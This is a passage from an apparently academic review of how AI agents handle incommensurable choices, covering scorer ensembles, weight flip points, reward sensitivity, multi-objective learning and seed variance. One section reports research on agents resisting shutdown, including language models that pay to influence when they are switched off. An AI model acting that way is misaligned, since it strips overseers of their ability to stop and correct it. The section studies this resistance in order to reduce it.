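The study tested reflexivity by offering the same portfolio twice, once as A and once as B. A perfect score of 1 meant that the model gave both labels the same probability, and 0 meant that it gave everything to one label. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, so on average one label received more than 95% of the probability the two shared. In a forced choice, consistently picking A over B therefore does not show that the model treats the options as different unless the researcher also swaps the labels, as Buchanan and Foster did in most of their other tests.

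A better experiment would let models answer "neither is better", repeat each question with one option slightly improved, and swap the labels each time. A model that answered "neither" to both versions, but chose the improved option over the original, would at least answer like someone who faces a hard choice.

### An ensemble that must agree

Wang sketches a solution to the Identification Problem that builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare someone facing a hard choice to a jury whose members each hold one of the permissible rankings. In Wang's design, an agent has several scorers, each with a different set of admissible objective weights. The agent prefers one option to another only if every scorer ranks it higher. It is indifferent if each scorer rates the two options equally, and it treats the choice as hard if the scorers disagree. An ordinary ensemble would hide this disagreement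 because it combines its models by a vote or an average.

Take five scorers that put weights of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 on lives saved.

| Weight on lives saved | A or B? | A+ or B? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | B | B |
| 0.45 | B | B |
| 0.50 | B | A+ |
| 0.55 | A | A+ |
| 0.60 | A | A+ |

B beats A and A+ beats B, each by three votes to two. A majority vote would therefore treat both choices as settled, and the small improvement would reverse the result. The ensemble ranks neither option above the other in either case. All five scorers rank A+ above A, so the ensemble's verdicts pass the small improvement test.

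Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, a method for making decisions when some numbers are uncertain. Robust optimisation assumes there is a correct weight that nobody knows exactly. Its most common form picks the option with the best worst case. A's lowest total in the range is 0.560 and B's is 0.588, so it would pick B and give no sign that the choice was hard.

The first difficulty with the ensemble is that the engineers have to set the range of weights. A beats B at any weight above about 0.516, so if they start the range at 0.52 instead of 0.40, every scorer ranks A higher and the agent no longer treats the choice as hard. They don't have to pick one correct weight, but their judgement of which weights are reasonable can still determine the outcome.

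The range also has sharp edges. B's greatest lead over A is 0.072. If A improves by 0.071 on both objectives, the agent still treats the choice as hard, but with an improvement of 0.073, it prefers A without reservation. Human hesitation usually fades more gradually. The agent could report the share of scorers that favour each option, but as with Hájek and Rabinowicz's degrees, those shares would depend on how the engineers spaced the weights.

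The ensemble also has trouble with ordinary indifference. Suppose a shopper is always indifferent between 2 apples and 3 oranges. She is then indifferent between a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges. A scorer with weights of 0.60 on apples and 0.40 on oranges gives both bundles 3.40. But a scorer with weights of 0.61 and 0.39 ranks the first bundle higher, by 3.39 to 3.34, and one with weights of 0.59 and 0.41 ranks the second higher, by 3.46 to 3.41. An ensemble that contained these scorers would therefore treat her indifference as incommensurability. Wang's example of a unanimous tie is two identical options.

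A defender could reply that only one exchange rate is admissible for this shopper, so her ensemble should contain only one scorer. That is fair, but the engineers would then have to know in advance whether her exchange rate is exact, which is what they wanted to learn from the ensemble.

Wang does not claim to have tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single scorer. If the scorers are neural networks, they may also disagree because of training differences unrelated to the objective weights. The agent might then report a hard choice when the scorers disagree only because of variation between training runs.

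### Training an agent to choose at random

Another line of research aims to stop advanced agents from resisting shutdown by training them to choose at random between options that they should not rank. An agent pursuing a goal may try to stay switched on to achieve more. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that an agent with no preference for longer runs would not have this reason to resist.

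Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, define preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. They want an agent to have preferences between many courses of action that last equally long, but none between courses that last for different times. For example, it should prefer collecting 3 coins before an early shutdown to collecting 2, but have no preference between either of these and collecting 2 coins before a late shutdown. The extra coin improves the early-shutdown option without making the agent prefer it to the late-shutdown one, so the agent's preferences are incomplete by the small improvement test.

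They tested the idea in a gridworld, a simple simulated maze of squares. The agent normally had 4 moves before shutdown, but stepping on a button gave it 4 more. It could reach a coin worth 2 without the button and a coin worth 3 with it. The agent played the same maze many times in a series, and the reward for collecting a coin was

reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the current run's position in the series, N is how many earlier runs in the series had the same length as the current one, and k is the number of possible lengths. The value of the coin is c, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The constant λ was 0.9.

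Suppose the agent chooses a short run first. If it collects the best coin in the second run, it receives 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, for another short run and 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05, for a long one. The agent therefore earns more by varying the length, but it cannot remember its earlier runs, so it cannot simply alternate. The best policy is to press the button with probability 0.5 and then collect the best coin within reach. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises expected reward over a series is fully random between lengths and fully effective within each length.

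They trained 10 agents with this reward and 10 with an ordinary one. They measured how randomly the agents chose between lengths by the entropy of the choice, which they call neutrality. Neutrality averaged 0.9945 with the new reward, equivalent to a split of about 54 to 46, and 0.199 with the ordinary reward, or about 97 to 3. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button. The new agents collected 90.0% of the value available for the length they had chosen, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary agents.

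In another maze, the researchers changed the value of one coin and left out the division by m, so that one length could yield much more reward than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which means a split no more lopsided than about 89 to 11, even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other. An agent that was indifferent only when the options were equal would have switched completely to the better one. However, the researchers trained new agents for each value, so they did not test how one trained agent responds to an improvement.

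In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks. They trained agents on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 others. Agents trained with two common algorithms had neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77 on the new mazes. They collected 74% and 75% of the available value, 11% and 18% more than agents with an ordinary reward. The researchers suspect that acting randomly made the agents less likely to memorise the training mazes. They also fine-tuned a language model on written descriptions of similar choices. On new descriptions, it reached a neutrality of 0.96 and always picked the best coin for the length it had chosen.

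A trained agent might still pay to change when it shuts down. Thornley and colleagues argue that this would be irrational, like deciding by coin toss and then paying someone to bias the coin. A LessWrong summary of the later research, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports a test of this with two language models. For Qwen, the average probability of paying to influence shutdown was 0.62 without the training and 0.30 with it. For Llama, the figures were 0.42 and 0.23.

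The agents in these experiments maximised a single number and still ended up with incomplete preferences, at least as their behaviour defines them, so Wang's argument does not extend to everything an optimiser might learn. This is consistent with the theorem about rewards, because the reward ranks or ties whole series of runs, while the incompleteness appears only within a single run, where the agent cannot see what it did in earlier runs.

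The designers decided in advance that runs of different lengths should go unranked and used the reward to train the agents to treat them that way, so the agents did not recognise any choice as hard. To get the same behaviour with organ rules, someone would first have to specify in the training process that A and B were incommensurable.

Random choice also makes a single decision as hard to predict as possible. If an agent presses the button half the time, the best forecast is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. For an ordinary agent that presses it 97% of the time, the error is about 0.03. But a forecaster can accurately predict how often the random agent will press the button over a thousand runs.

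### Recognition without resolution

Even if an ensemble works and an agent correctly reports that A and B are incommensurable, the agent still has to act. According to Wang, it can hand the choice to a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the choice itself. Arbitrary picking is easy to program, since the agent can draw a random number or drop all the scorers except one. Wang does not count this as resolving the choice, because the agent still has no preference afterwards.

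For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation. If Sartre's student had thought about his situation and decided to fight, he would have changed what mattered most to him, and so changed who he was. A coin toss would not have done that. Wang says that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in a comparable way. Some systems can modify their own reward functions, but only within a learning process that people designed for their own purposes. Wang admits that this claim is hard to prove and relies on expert opinion.

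The difference between resolving a hard choice and picking at random may matter for responsibility. A random draw breaks the causal link between an agent's internal state and its choice, which partly releases the agent from accountability. Wang argues that if some AI agents should ever be accountable for hard choices, they would have to resolve them. Most philosophers doubt that AI agents can be accountable at all, so this is only a tentative reason to build agents that can resolve hard choices.

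Wang also gives reasons against building agents that can change their own objectives. Such an agent may change them in ways that people do not want, and some trade-offs between values should perhaps always be for people to make. The agent's decisions would also be harder to explain and its objectives harder to track. A forecaster who knew the objectives in its training recipe could not assume that the agent still had them when it chose between A and B.

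## How small changes in objective weights change behaviour

Most agents with several objectives maximise a weighted sum, so what they do in a hard choice depends on the exact objective weights. Take organ rules A and B again, and let w be the weight on lives saved. Their totals are

total of A = 0.40 + 0.40w

total of B = 0.72 − 0.22w.

Both totals change smoothly with the weight w. Raising w by 0.01 adds 0.004 to A's total and subtracts 0.0022 from B's. The totals are equal at w = 0.32/0.62, or about 0.516. The agent chooses B below this flip point and A above it.

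Raising the weight on lives saved from 0.515 to 0.517 increases the best available total by only about 0.0001. But it switches the agent's choice from B to A, which raises the score for lives saved from 0.50 to 0.80 and lowers the score for fairness from 0.72 to 0.40. Much larger changes have no effect on the choice if they don't cross the weight at which it switches. For example, the agent chooses B at both 0.1 and 0.5.

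When two options are incommensurable, each has the higher total at some admissible weight, so there is always a flip point within the admissible range where their totals cross. If one option is better than the other, their totals cannot cross within that range. An engineer can therefore change the outcome of a choice between incommensurable options by picking a different admissible weight, unless a third option beats both.

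Older research sometimes overlooked the difference between an agent's total reward and its choices. In *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions*, Kusari and How (2019) wanted to avoid retraining an agent whenever someone changed its objective weights. They solved a problem for a few sets of weights and used a statistical method to estimate the values in between. In one simulated maze, they varied the penalty for each step from 0 to 0.5 in increments of 0.1. Their estimates for a penalty of 0.23 had a mean squared error of about 0.000015.

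Kusari and How also claimed that policies change smoothly as the weights change, but the organ rules are a counterexample. The agent switches directly between A and B because there is no rule halfway between them. Even the best total has a corner at the flip point, where its slope changes from −0.22 to 0.40. Kusari and How's proof limits how fast the best total can change, but does not rule out corners.

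### Options that no weighted sum selects

The agent never selects rule C, even though C is Pareto-optimal and might seem a natural compromise between A and B. C's total is 0.55 + 0.07w, which beats A's only when w is below about 0.455 and B's only when w is above about 0.586, and no weight meets both conditions.

A graph with lives saved on the horizontal axis and fairness on the vertical axis shows why C never has the highest total. All points with the same total lie on a straight line, and the weight determines its slope. Maximising the total means moving this line outwards until it reaches the last option. C lies below the straight line that joins A and B. At C's score of 0.62 for lives saved, that line has a fairness of 0.592, but C has only 0.55. Whatever the slope of the moving line, it therefore passes C before it has passed both A and B.

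Using A in 40% of cases and B in 60% would give averages of 0.62 and 0.592, which is better than C, but an authority that has to adopt one rule can't mix them. If C's fairness were 0.60, C would lie above the line between A and B, and the agent would choose it at weights between 0.50 and about 0.526. Its choice would then change in two smaller jumps, from B to C and from C to A, instead of one large jump from B to A.

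The set of Pareto-optimal options is called the Pareto front. Options like C lie in its concave parts, and they can be common. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard test problem in which a submarine searches for treasure and must trade the treasure's value against time. Ten of the submarine's policies are Pareto-optimal, but weighted sums can select only four of them.

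The problem is not always serious. In an experiment on reducing bias, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared weighted sums with a method that can reach concave parts of the Pareto front. The two methods found similar fronts, although weighted sums needed more settings to cover theirs.

Trying many weights can also produce few distinct policies. An engineer who trained eleven agents, with weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, would get B six times and A five times, assuming that training always found the best rule. *SURF* (2026) calls this uneven coverage a geometric sampling bias and proposes choosing weights so that the policies spread evenly along the front.

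### From rewards to policies

Choosing an organ rule is a single decision, but many agents make a long series of decisions, and changing the objective weights alters the reward at every step. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines how the best policy depends on the reward function. It uses action values Q(s, a), the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with the current one.

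Suppose someone changes the reward function by at most ε in any state. The optimal action values then change by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the values can change by up to ten times as much as the reward, but small changes in reward still produce proportionally small changes in value.

Changes in policy have no such limit where actions tie. Xu proves this by adding a tiny amount ε to the value of one of two actions tied for best, then constructing a reward function that produces exactly the new values. This function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, so a small enough ε makes it as close to the original as one likes. Yet the raised action is now the only best one, so a policy that used to choose the other must switch.

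Randomising between tied actions does not prevent the jump. Suppose a policy divides its probability equally among m tied actions, and a tiny change in reward makes one of them best. The probability of that action rises from 1/m to 1, and the others fall from 1/m to 0. The total variation distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, which here is

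½ × [(1 − 1/m) + (m − 1) × 1/m] = (m − 1)/m.

The jump is 0.5 with two tied actions and 0.9 with ten, however small the change in reward.

Where the best action has a clear lead, Xu's bound on values implies a safe region. Suppose that the margin is at least δ in every state. A reward change of at most ε can lower the value of the best action by ε/(1 − γ) and raise a rival's by the same amount, so it can close a gap of at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The policy therefore cannot change if

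ε < δ(1 − γ)/2.

Even outside this region, the best action can change only in states with a small margin. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this in a similar setting. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) also uses a margin to show that the best policy stays fixed when the problem changes slightly.

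The same reasoning applies to objective weights. With two objectives whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing w by 0.01 changes the weighted reward by at most 0.01. For the organ rules at w = 0.5, γ is 0 because there is only one decision, and the margin is 0.010, so the preferred rule stays the same if each total changes by less than 0.005. A's total changes fastest, by 0.4 times the change in w, so the guarantee covers weight changes of up to 0.0125. This is somewhat conservative, since the preferred rule actually changes when w moves by about 0.016.

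The guarantee is weak for agents that plan far ahead. With the same margin and γ = 0.99, it covers reward changes only up to 0.00005. However, many language models receive a reward only at the end of an answer. A change in that reward counts once instead of accumulating, so the limit is again δ/2.

### Ties, near-ties and noise

Exact ties are rare. A and B tie at only one weight, so an engineer who picked a weight at random would almost certainly miss it, and Xu's result about jumps would not strictly apply to that engineer's agent.

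A small change in objective weights can reverse an agent's choice between two nearly tied options. If options A and B tie at a weight w between 0.50 and 0.52, for example, moving w from 0.50 to 0.52 can change the choice from B to A. Suppose an agent faces 10,000 kinds of decision, each with one such flip point, and the flip points are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Changing w by 0.01 would then change about 100 of its choices. The agent's average scores might change gradually, but someone affected by one of those 100 decisions would see it reversed.

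Xu also argues that exact ties are common in language-model training. If a model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every route to a correct answer earns the same reward. A small bonus for a particular format, or a small penalty for length, can then determine which route the model favours. Xu's example is a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that deducts 0.0003 for every token by which an answer misses a target length. However, an answer that misses its target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, which is not small compared with the reward of 1.

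Noise makes the outcome of a near-tie harder to predict, because training estimates action values from samples and a small error can put either option ahead. *Poisson Tangent Limits and Critical Policy Switching for Sampled Bellman Operators* (Xu, 2026) analyses what happens at an exact tie when an algorithm picks the best action from a finite pool of samples. As the pool grows, the pick approaches a random draw from the tied actions, so one can calculate the probability of each action but not predict which will be picked. Xu suggests that noise in training could likewise push a model from one near-best strategy to another, but does not analyse this formally.

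A flip between two options with almost the same total can still matter. It would hardly matter if the total measured everything people care about, but in a hard choice it does not, because no single exchange rate between the objectives is correct. The patients affected by the organ rules would notice a change of 0.30 in lives saved even if the total had barely moved.

### Xu's experiments with three reward models

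Xu tested the theory on a model built from Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which handles images and text. The training used three kinds of prompts, on safety, human values and general tasks, and a separate reward model scored the answers to each kind. Xu then compared three trained models.

| Model | Safety reward model | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model-1 | Original | Full set |
| Model-2 | Slightly altered | Full set |
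| Model-3 | Original | About 200 ambiguous prompts removed |

Human annotators had found the removed prompts hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes led to large differences from Model-1 on safety and human-values tests that were unlike the training data. Xu concludes that the final policy is extremely sensitive to the rewards and the data.

The results do not establish this because Xu reports one model for each condition and mentions no repeated runs with different random seeds, so the shifts cannot be separated from variation between training runs. Xu says two software frameworks gave comparable training curves and final performance, which suggests some stability, but gives no figures for the comparison.

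Xu also does not report how much the altered safety model changed the rewards, so a "slight" modification could still have changed many scores substantially. Xu did not vary an objective weight. Each prompt had one reward model, so the experiment did not directly test how a model trades off two scores for the same answer. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical testing.

### Smoothing the choice

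Designers can avoid sudden jumps by rewarding an agent for keeping its choices random. This method, called entropy regularisation, adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a temperature α, to the reward at each step. A higher temperature produces more random choices. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), a rule called softmax.

For two options, this is the logit formula that described the careless official's choices, with α in place of τ.

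At a temperature of 0.05, raising w from 0.50 to 0.55 turns B's lead of 0.010 into a lead of 0.021 for A, and the probability of A rises from 0.45 to 0.60. Without the entropy bonus, that probability would jump from 0 to 1.

Xu proves that this smoothing works in general. If the rewards change by at most ε, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is at most

ε / (2α(1 − γ)).

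In the organ example, moving w from 0.50 to 0.55 changes A's total by 0.02 and B's by less. The probability of A can therefore change by at most 0.20, and it actually changes by about 0.15. A lower temperature allows a larger change. At a temperature of 0.005, the same change in w moves the probability of A from 0.12 to 0.99.

The drawback is that the agent often chooses an option with a lower total. At w = 0.50, it picks A 45% of the time although B scores higher. If C is also available, the agent picks it about 25% of the time, even though no weighted sum ranks C first. The agent also becomes less reliable in easy choices. A+ scores 0.02 higher than A at every weight, but an agent with this temperature would still choose A about 40% of the time. Xu adds that the extra randomness can make a language model's answers less decisive and raise the probability of subtly flawed ones.

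Random choice makes single decisions harder to predict, but a forecaster who is slightly wrong about w will be only slightly wrong about how often the agent chooses each rule.

This benefit can disappear when someone uses the trained agent. If the operator always takes the most probable action, the choice flips from B to A at 0.516, as before.

Developers of language models often use a related penalty to discourage a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. Xu argues that this penalty can break ties in favour of what the original model would have done. In Xu's own experiments, its coefficient was 0.001. With α = 0.001, the formula allows a complete reversal once the reward changes by 0.002, even if γ is 0, so the penalty may have done little to prevent jumps.

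### Totals that are not weighted sums

A designer who wants the agent to be able to choose C can combine the scores differently. Judging each rule by its lowest score selects C, because C's lowest is 0.55, compared with 0.50 for B and 0.40 for A. Maximising lives saved among rules with a fairness score of at least 0.50 also selects C. But non-linear combinations like these can make learning less stable.

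*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a formula that gives more importance to whichever objective is doing worst. The formula could in principle reach concave parts of the Pareto front, but adapting it to the training algorithm introduced more variance than the algorithm could adequately control.

In multi-objective Q-learning, an agent learns the average result of each action on every objective, then uses a utility function to turn each action's averages into one number. Vamplew and colleagues describe two further problems with this method. The first, which they call value-function interference, arises because the utility of an average can differ from the average utility.

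Their example has three objectives, and the utility is twice the first score minus the product of the other two. One action yields (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability. Both results have a utility of 14 − 5 = 9, but their average, (7, −3, −3), has a utility of 14 − 9 = 5. A second action always yields (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. An agent that stores only averages prefers the second action, although the first always does better. The researchers ran 100 trials at each combination of settings. At learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one of the trials ended with the wrong action.

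Interference can also occur in an environment without randomness. In another experiment, the agent first chose between two branches. The first offered a choice between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), and the best result on the second was (8, −3, −3). Because the two results on the first branch tie, the agent chose between them at random. It therefore learned their average as the value of that branch and often took the second branch by mistake. Always breaking the tie the same way reduced the share of trials with this mistake by almost 30 percentage points.

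A tiny change to the reward helped even more. When Vamplew and colleagues lowered one score in one of the tied results by 0.0001, almost all agents learned the best policy. The best result on the first branch still had a utility of 9, against 7 on the second, so the change was far too small to affect which branch was best. Within the safe region the best policy stays the same, but a tiny change can still affect whether a learning algorithm finds it.

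This kind of interference does not affect weighted sums. If two results have the same weighted total, so does any average of them.

The second problem is that Q-learning tends to overestimate action values, especially when a neural network estimates them. Overestimating every score by the same amount does not change how a weighted sum ranks the options. With a fairness threshold of 0.50, however, overestimating every score by 0.10 would raise A's fairness from 0.40 to the threshold, and the agent would choose A instead of C.

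Vamplew and colleagues added errors to the true scores of the ten Pareto-optimal policies from the submarine problem, then made 1,000 choices with each type of utility function. When every option had the same error, choices based on a weighted sum never changed, but using a threshold led to many mistakes even when the error was very small. In one case, the error carried a policy over the time limit and moved it from eighth place to first. A formula based on the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result was less sensitive than the threshold. When the errors differed between options, weighted sums also led to mistakes, though fewer than the threshold did.

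### Objective weights in language-model training

According to *SAW* (2026), the standard way to train a language model on several objectives is to combine them in a weighted sum and keep the weights fixed during training. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) warns that the choice of weights is often subjective and strongly affects the result.

Many experiments concern the trade-off between correct answers and short ones. A common approach gives a correct answer a reward of 1 minus a penalty for its length, and a wrong answer a reward of 0. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty often makes models perform worse. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) explains that too high a penalty can push the reward for long, correct answers towards zero. The model then learns to write shorter answers, and accuracy collapses once they are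 too short for it to solve the problem.

Changing an objective weight does not always have the intended effect. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), models wrote excessively long answers whether the weight on length was lower or higher than the weight on accuracy. When it was lower, the models learned that longer reasoning improved their chance of a correct answer. When it was higher, the accuracy reward still had more influence because the two rewards were on different scales. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a score that varies by 0.01 has less effect than a weight of 0.2 on a score that varies by 1. A forecaster who knows only the weights could therefore misjudge which objective will dominate.

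*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of controlling answer length across three models and two kinds of task, and found that the best strength of control depended on the method and the model. Lengthening answers made the most common one more accurate, but also made answers to the same question more varied. Changing the length penalty can therefore change how predictable a single answer is.

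Some methods adjust the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports experiments in which the models quickly learned to be concise, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. To predict the result, a forecaster would need to know both the starting weights and how the method changes them.

Weighted sums can also give irregular results, as *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) found when using them to explore different preferences in a language-model task. It attributes the irregularity to the complicated relation between a network's parameters and its performance, which makes the problem highly non-convex.

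Sometimes a separate setting matters more than the balance between rewards. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with two rewards and a regulariser, a term meant to keep training stable. Without the regulariser, training collapsed after about 240 steps, and accuracy in mathematics fell to between 1% and 2%. Using both rewards rather than either alone delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. This experiment removed the regulariser entirely, so it does not show that small changes to its strength are dangerous.

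Other systems tolerate large changes. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tested 30 combinations of reward settings for a model that predicts movement paths, and training did not collapse in any of them. Raising one coefficient from 0.1 to 1.0 changed the average error of roughly 21 centimetres by no more than about 1 centimetre. The study limits its conclusion to the range it tested.

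A change in the coefficient can make some predicted paths better and others worse but leave the average stable, because the gains and losses cancel out. To find out how sensitive individual outputs are, researchers would have to compare the predictions for each case before and after the change.

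## How random seeds and small parameter changes alter behaviour

An agent's behaviour can change even when the objective weights stay the same. Retraining with a new random seed, compressing a finished network, and training it a little further all produce different network parameters. These differences affect behaviour most in situations where the original training did not firmly settle what the agent should do.

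### Many networks fit the same training

Training looks for network parameters that give good results on the training data, but many different settings can do equally well. Suppose an agent learns to score organ rules with the formula

score = a × lives saved + b × fairness,

where a and b are network parameters that start at random values. In the training data, every rule happens to score the same on fairness as on lives saved, and the correct total is that same number. Any a and b that add up to 1 then fit the data perfectly.

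The random seed determines which of these settings the agent ends up with. Because the two inputs are always equal, ordinary training changes a and b by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them never changes. With one seed, they might start at 0.3 and 0.1 and end at 0.6 and 0.4. With another, they might start at 0.1 and 0.3 and end at 0.4 and 0.6. Both agents would score perfectly on a test on similar rules, but the first prefers A to B, by 0.640 to 0.588, and the second prefers B to A, by 0.632 to 0.560.

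D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on new data similar to the training data. A procedure that selects models only on that performance returns an arbitrary one of them. The researchers changed details such as the random seed in systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Accuracy on data similar to the training data stayed the same, but the models gave different results in tests of other behaviour.

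D'Amour and colleagues distinguished underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong thing. For example, one system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A new seed probably would not fix that fault, because using the marks improved accuracy on the training data. Underspecified training can give two models different faults, so a developer who has found one model's faults cannot assume that the other has the same ones.

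### How often two training runs would disagree

Designers can set how objectives trade off by fixing their weights, but chance still affects the resulting policy because training only approximates the best one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists sensitivity to starting parameters among the weaknesses of reinforcement learning and warns that training can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that something is wrong.

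A simple model shows what such errors do to the choice between rules A and B. Suppose that each total the agent learns differs from the true one by a random error, drawn independently for each rule and each training run from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. At a weight of 0.50 on lives saved, B's true total is 0.010 higher than A's. The error in the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028. A run chooses A if this error favours A by more than B's lead, so

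P(a run chooses A) = Φ(−0.010 / 0.028) ≈ 0.36,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Two runs disagree if one chooses A and the other chooses B, which has a probability of 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 0.46.

| Weight on lives saved | Leading rule and its margin | Runs that choose the other rule | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | B by 0.072 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
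| 0.50 | B by 0.010 | 36% | 46% |
| 0.60 | A by 0.052 | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| 0.70 | A by 0.114 | 0.003% | 0.006% |

At a weight of 0.70, only about one pair of runs in 18,000 would disagree. The other three weights in the table are admissible, so A and B are incommensurable whichever of those weights the engineer picks. But the share of pairs that disagree depends on the margin at that weight, and is 1.1% at one of the three and 46% at another.

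The share of runs that choose A also depends on the size of the errors. If their standard deviation were 0.005, only 8% of runs would choose A at a weight of 0.50. If a seed that overestimates one total tends to overestimate the other, the errors partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.9 between them, 13% of runs would choose A. Errors can also lead a run to choose an option that would not rank first at any weight if the totals were correct. Rule C is such an option. If it were available and its total had the same kind of independent error, about 11% of runs at a weight of 0.50 would choose it.

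A trained agent of this kind would make the same choice every time, so a developer who trained one and tested it repeatedly would see no variation.

### Experiments with different seeds

Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then tested them in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agents usually went for the gem, which suggests they had learned to look for colour rather than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) simplified the maze, which cut training from 40 hours of processor time to about 40 minutes and let them train more than 1,000 agents.

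Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the training mazes. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. When the choice was between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

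The agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent could learn to find a yellow line through either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents that relied on the green channel later preferred green lines, while those that relied on the red channel preferred the yellow gem. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

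In the largest experiment, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background and tested each in 11 situations with two objects. Only agent 439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the maze competently. If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, a developer who trains ten has about a 2% chance of seeing one. However, they found this agent by searching 22 measurements of each agent for outliers, and in a search that wide, some agent was likely to look unusual.

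These agents had a single objective, to reach the goal. Colour and shape had always pointed to the same object during training and conflicted only in the tests. The experiment therefore demonstrates underspecification but doesn't test how agents trade off objectives.

Language models' safety test results also vary with the random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled as its harmfulness score. In the most extreme case, the scores of a Llama model with about a billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds after four passes through the data, a difference of about 40 requests.

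Part of this range probably comes from sampling variation, because Fraser and colleagues describe it when discussing tests in which the models drew their words at random. Their results were predictable in one respect, since fine-tuning substantially raised the average harmfulness score for both models and both datasets. The experiment did not involve a hard choice between helpfulness and harmlessness, although the two conflict when someone makes an unsafe request. The fine-tuning only taught the models to imitate example answers, and only refusal counted as correct in the test.

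Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a case closer to an agent with competing aims. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking too often disrupts the conversation, but staying silent can leave a mistake uncorrected. One reward counted only correct decisions. A second added a 30% bonus if a correct decision depended on the model's written reasoning.

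To measure how much the decisions depended on the reasoning, the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway in one test and replaced it with meaningless filler in another. Before the extra training, filler changed 40.3% of the decisions and cutting changed 27.7%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points indicates that the content of the reasoning mattered, because fewer decisions changed with half of the real reasoning than with filler. The researchers then trained three agents with each reward.

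| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| With the reasoning bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

With the simpler reward, the effect was positive for two seeds and negative for the third, and each result was statistically significant. The significance tests account for variation between conversations with the same trained model, but a new training run can still reverse the result. The averages for the two rewards differ by 0.056, while the three runs with the simpler reward span 0.180. Mendi and Bent conclude that someone who trained one agent per reward could mistake the effect of the seed for an effect of the reward.

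The simpler reward treated all correct decisions alike, so it set a fixed trade-off between interrupting and staying silent. The comparison between seeds measured how much the agents relied on their reasoning, not how often two agents made different decisions about the same conversation. It therefore supports training several agents before drawing conclusions about a reward, but it does not show how seeds affect a choice between options that share no common scale.

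### What stays the same across seeds

Average results often change much less than individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten training runs for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds changed the starting parameters and how the training text was shuffled. Within each size, nearly all the runs reached similar accuracy. Runs of every size also went through the same phases of learning at about the same time. Only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy, and both had sudden jumps in training error.

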